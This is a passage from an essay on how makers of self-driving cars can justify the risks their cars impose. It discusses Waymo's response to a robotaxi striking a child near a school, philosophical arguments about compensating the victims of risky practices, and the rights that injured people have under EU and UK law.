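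The statement contains little else that a justification needs. Waymo did not say what rule governs its cars' speed near schools or provide evidence of how they behave there. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show a Waymo vehicle had earlier made contact with a child. Waymo did say it would cooperate with the regulator, which somewhat helps anyone who wants to contest its account.

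*It did brake* (electrive, 2026) criticises Waymo for expressing no regret towards the child or her family. Waymo was writing for the public, and a company under investigation has legal reasons to be brief, but it could have expressed regret without admitting fault. Its tone still matters to the people involved. Telling them that the girl's injury demonstrates the value of the product that hit her treats the crash as a success, and she may reasonably disagree.

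The emphasis on her sudden appearance could also suggest she was responsible. Police told reporters she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That helps explain the crash but does little to weaken her complaint, because nine-year-olds often misjudge traffic, which is why schools have crossing guards and special speed limits.

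The regulator can ask for more than the family can. It asked Waymo to briefly explain the decision-making that led to each collision and to provide video and the car's planned paths. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces these questions, apparently without the answers. The public version of the company's mandatory crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850*, also omits the exact date and the street names. There are good reasons to protect a child's privacy and some trade secrets. But an explanation that only officials can read does not answer the child's complaint, and the family could receive information that the public does not.

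### Compensation as part of the justification

People who suffer harm often need money more than an account of why it happened. Compensation can also help to justify a policy in advance. Endörfer illustrates this with Jeb, an Amish farmer under the flight paths who loses an arm to falling debris. Officials could prohibit air travel, permit it without compensation, or permit it and compensate the people it injures. If compensation is affordable, Jeb can reasonably reject a principle that permits flying without compensation, because paying him would leave him much better off while others kept nearly all the benefits.

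Ex ante contractualists seem able to agree, since a promise of compensation improves Jeb's prospects. But Endörfer argues that they can't explain why the money should go to the people who are actually injured. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the loss of an arm, and each of ten million people has a one in a million chance of losing one. Officials could pay $500,000 to each victim or 50 cents to everyone at risk. Either way, each person can expect 50 cents on average. People who cared only about the average would therefore prefer a scheme that paid everyone a dollar to one that paid each victim $500,000. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after his injury, that the dollar he had already received was his compensation.

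One reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds, and that the higher total cost is no objection for a contractualist because many people would share it. His own figures make the second claim doubtful. Paying $10,000 to each of ten million people costs $100 billion. Split among a hundred million passengers, that is $1,000 each, compared with five cents each for compensating the ten victims, and a passenger could reasonably object to paying that much. Endörfer's answer would succeed if a few dollars were enough to satisfy people, which is likely for such a small risk.

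Another reply is that people have a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer argues that if the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be, but if it is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They would then have no reason to prohibit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

Ex ante contractualists can accept the generous duty. Under Frick's decomposition test, a refusal to pay Jeb needs its own justification, because it is a separate act that comes after the accident. By then he has certainly lost an arm, and helping him would cost each passenger five cents, so the refusal is very hard to justify to him unless he freely sold his claim in advance. The ex ante view also keeps some of its advantage over the ex post view, because money cannot compensate a person for dying.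 Endörfer accepts that the ex post view remains demanding when a practice will foreseeably kill people and nobody would suffer a comparable harm without it. His argument therefore shows that payments in advance are not enough, but it doesn't show that ex ante contractualists can require nothing more.

Compensation is also not always enough to justify putting people at risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a mostly loaded revolver at a stranger's legs, provided they pay for any injuries. Full payment would not make this acceptable, because the rule is disrespectful to the stranger whatever the outcome. Nor could a company use compensation to justify programming its cars to aim at homeless people. Paying the cyclist at the junction would not explain why the car did not hit the barrier instead. Compensation can help to justify a danger that remains after the makers have chosen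 a fair policy and taken reasonable precautions.

When a self-driving car kills someone, the family can receive support, but the victim, who had the strongest complaint, receives nothing. The car's makers therefore have to justify the risk of death without relying on compensation.

### What victims can demand by law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers systems that hospitals use for emergency triage, so a patient whom such a system placed last could demand an explanation, but Article 86 would not require the hospital to show that its ranking was fair. A cyclist whom a car swerved into could not demand even an explanation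 under the Act, because vehicles come under separate type-approval rules and are exempt from almost all of the Act's provisions, including Article 86.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful after a crash. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, but must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

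The Directive also reduces the advantage a maker might gain from an opaque system. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. A maker that cannot account for what its car did may therefore lose a case it could have won with better records.

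But the claimant has to establish that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. The company could argue that the car swerved exactly as it should have, to minimise total risk. A court might reject that argument, especially if it saw the figures for the barrier, but the Directive has no rule about how a car should share risk between people. The Directive also provides compensation for death, injury and other specified damage, but not for having been in danger, so a cyclist who escaped unhurt could not use it to find out why the car had swerved.

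Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on the state. The government authorises self-driving vehicles and holds a company responsible for how each one drives. It must also publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations. Companies commit an offence if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they must provide, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury. Inspectors can investigate crashes to reduce future risks, but not to establish blame.

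The Act gives an injured person no separate right to a justification from the company. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist does not have to prove a defect, which makes a claim much easier than suing the manufacturer. It also means the insurer can settle the claim before anyone has told the cyclist that the car could have hit a barrier instead.
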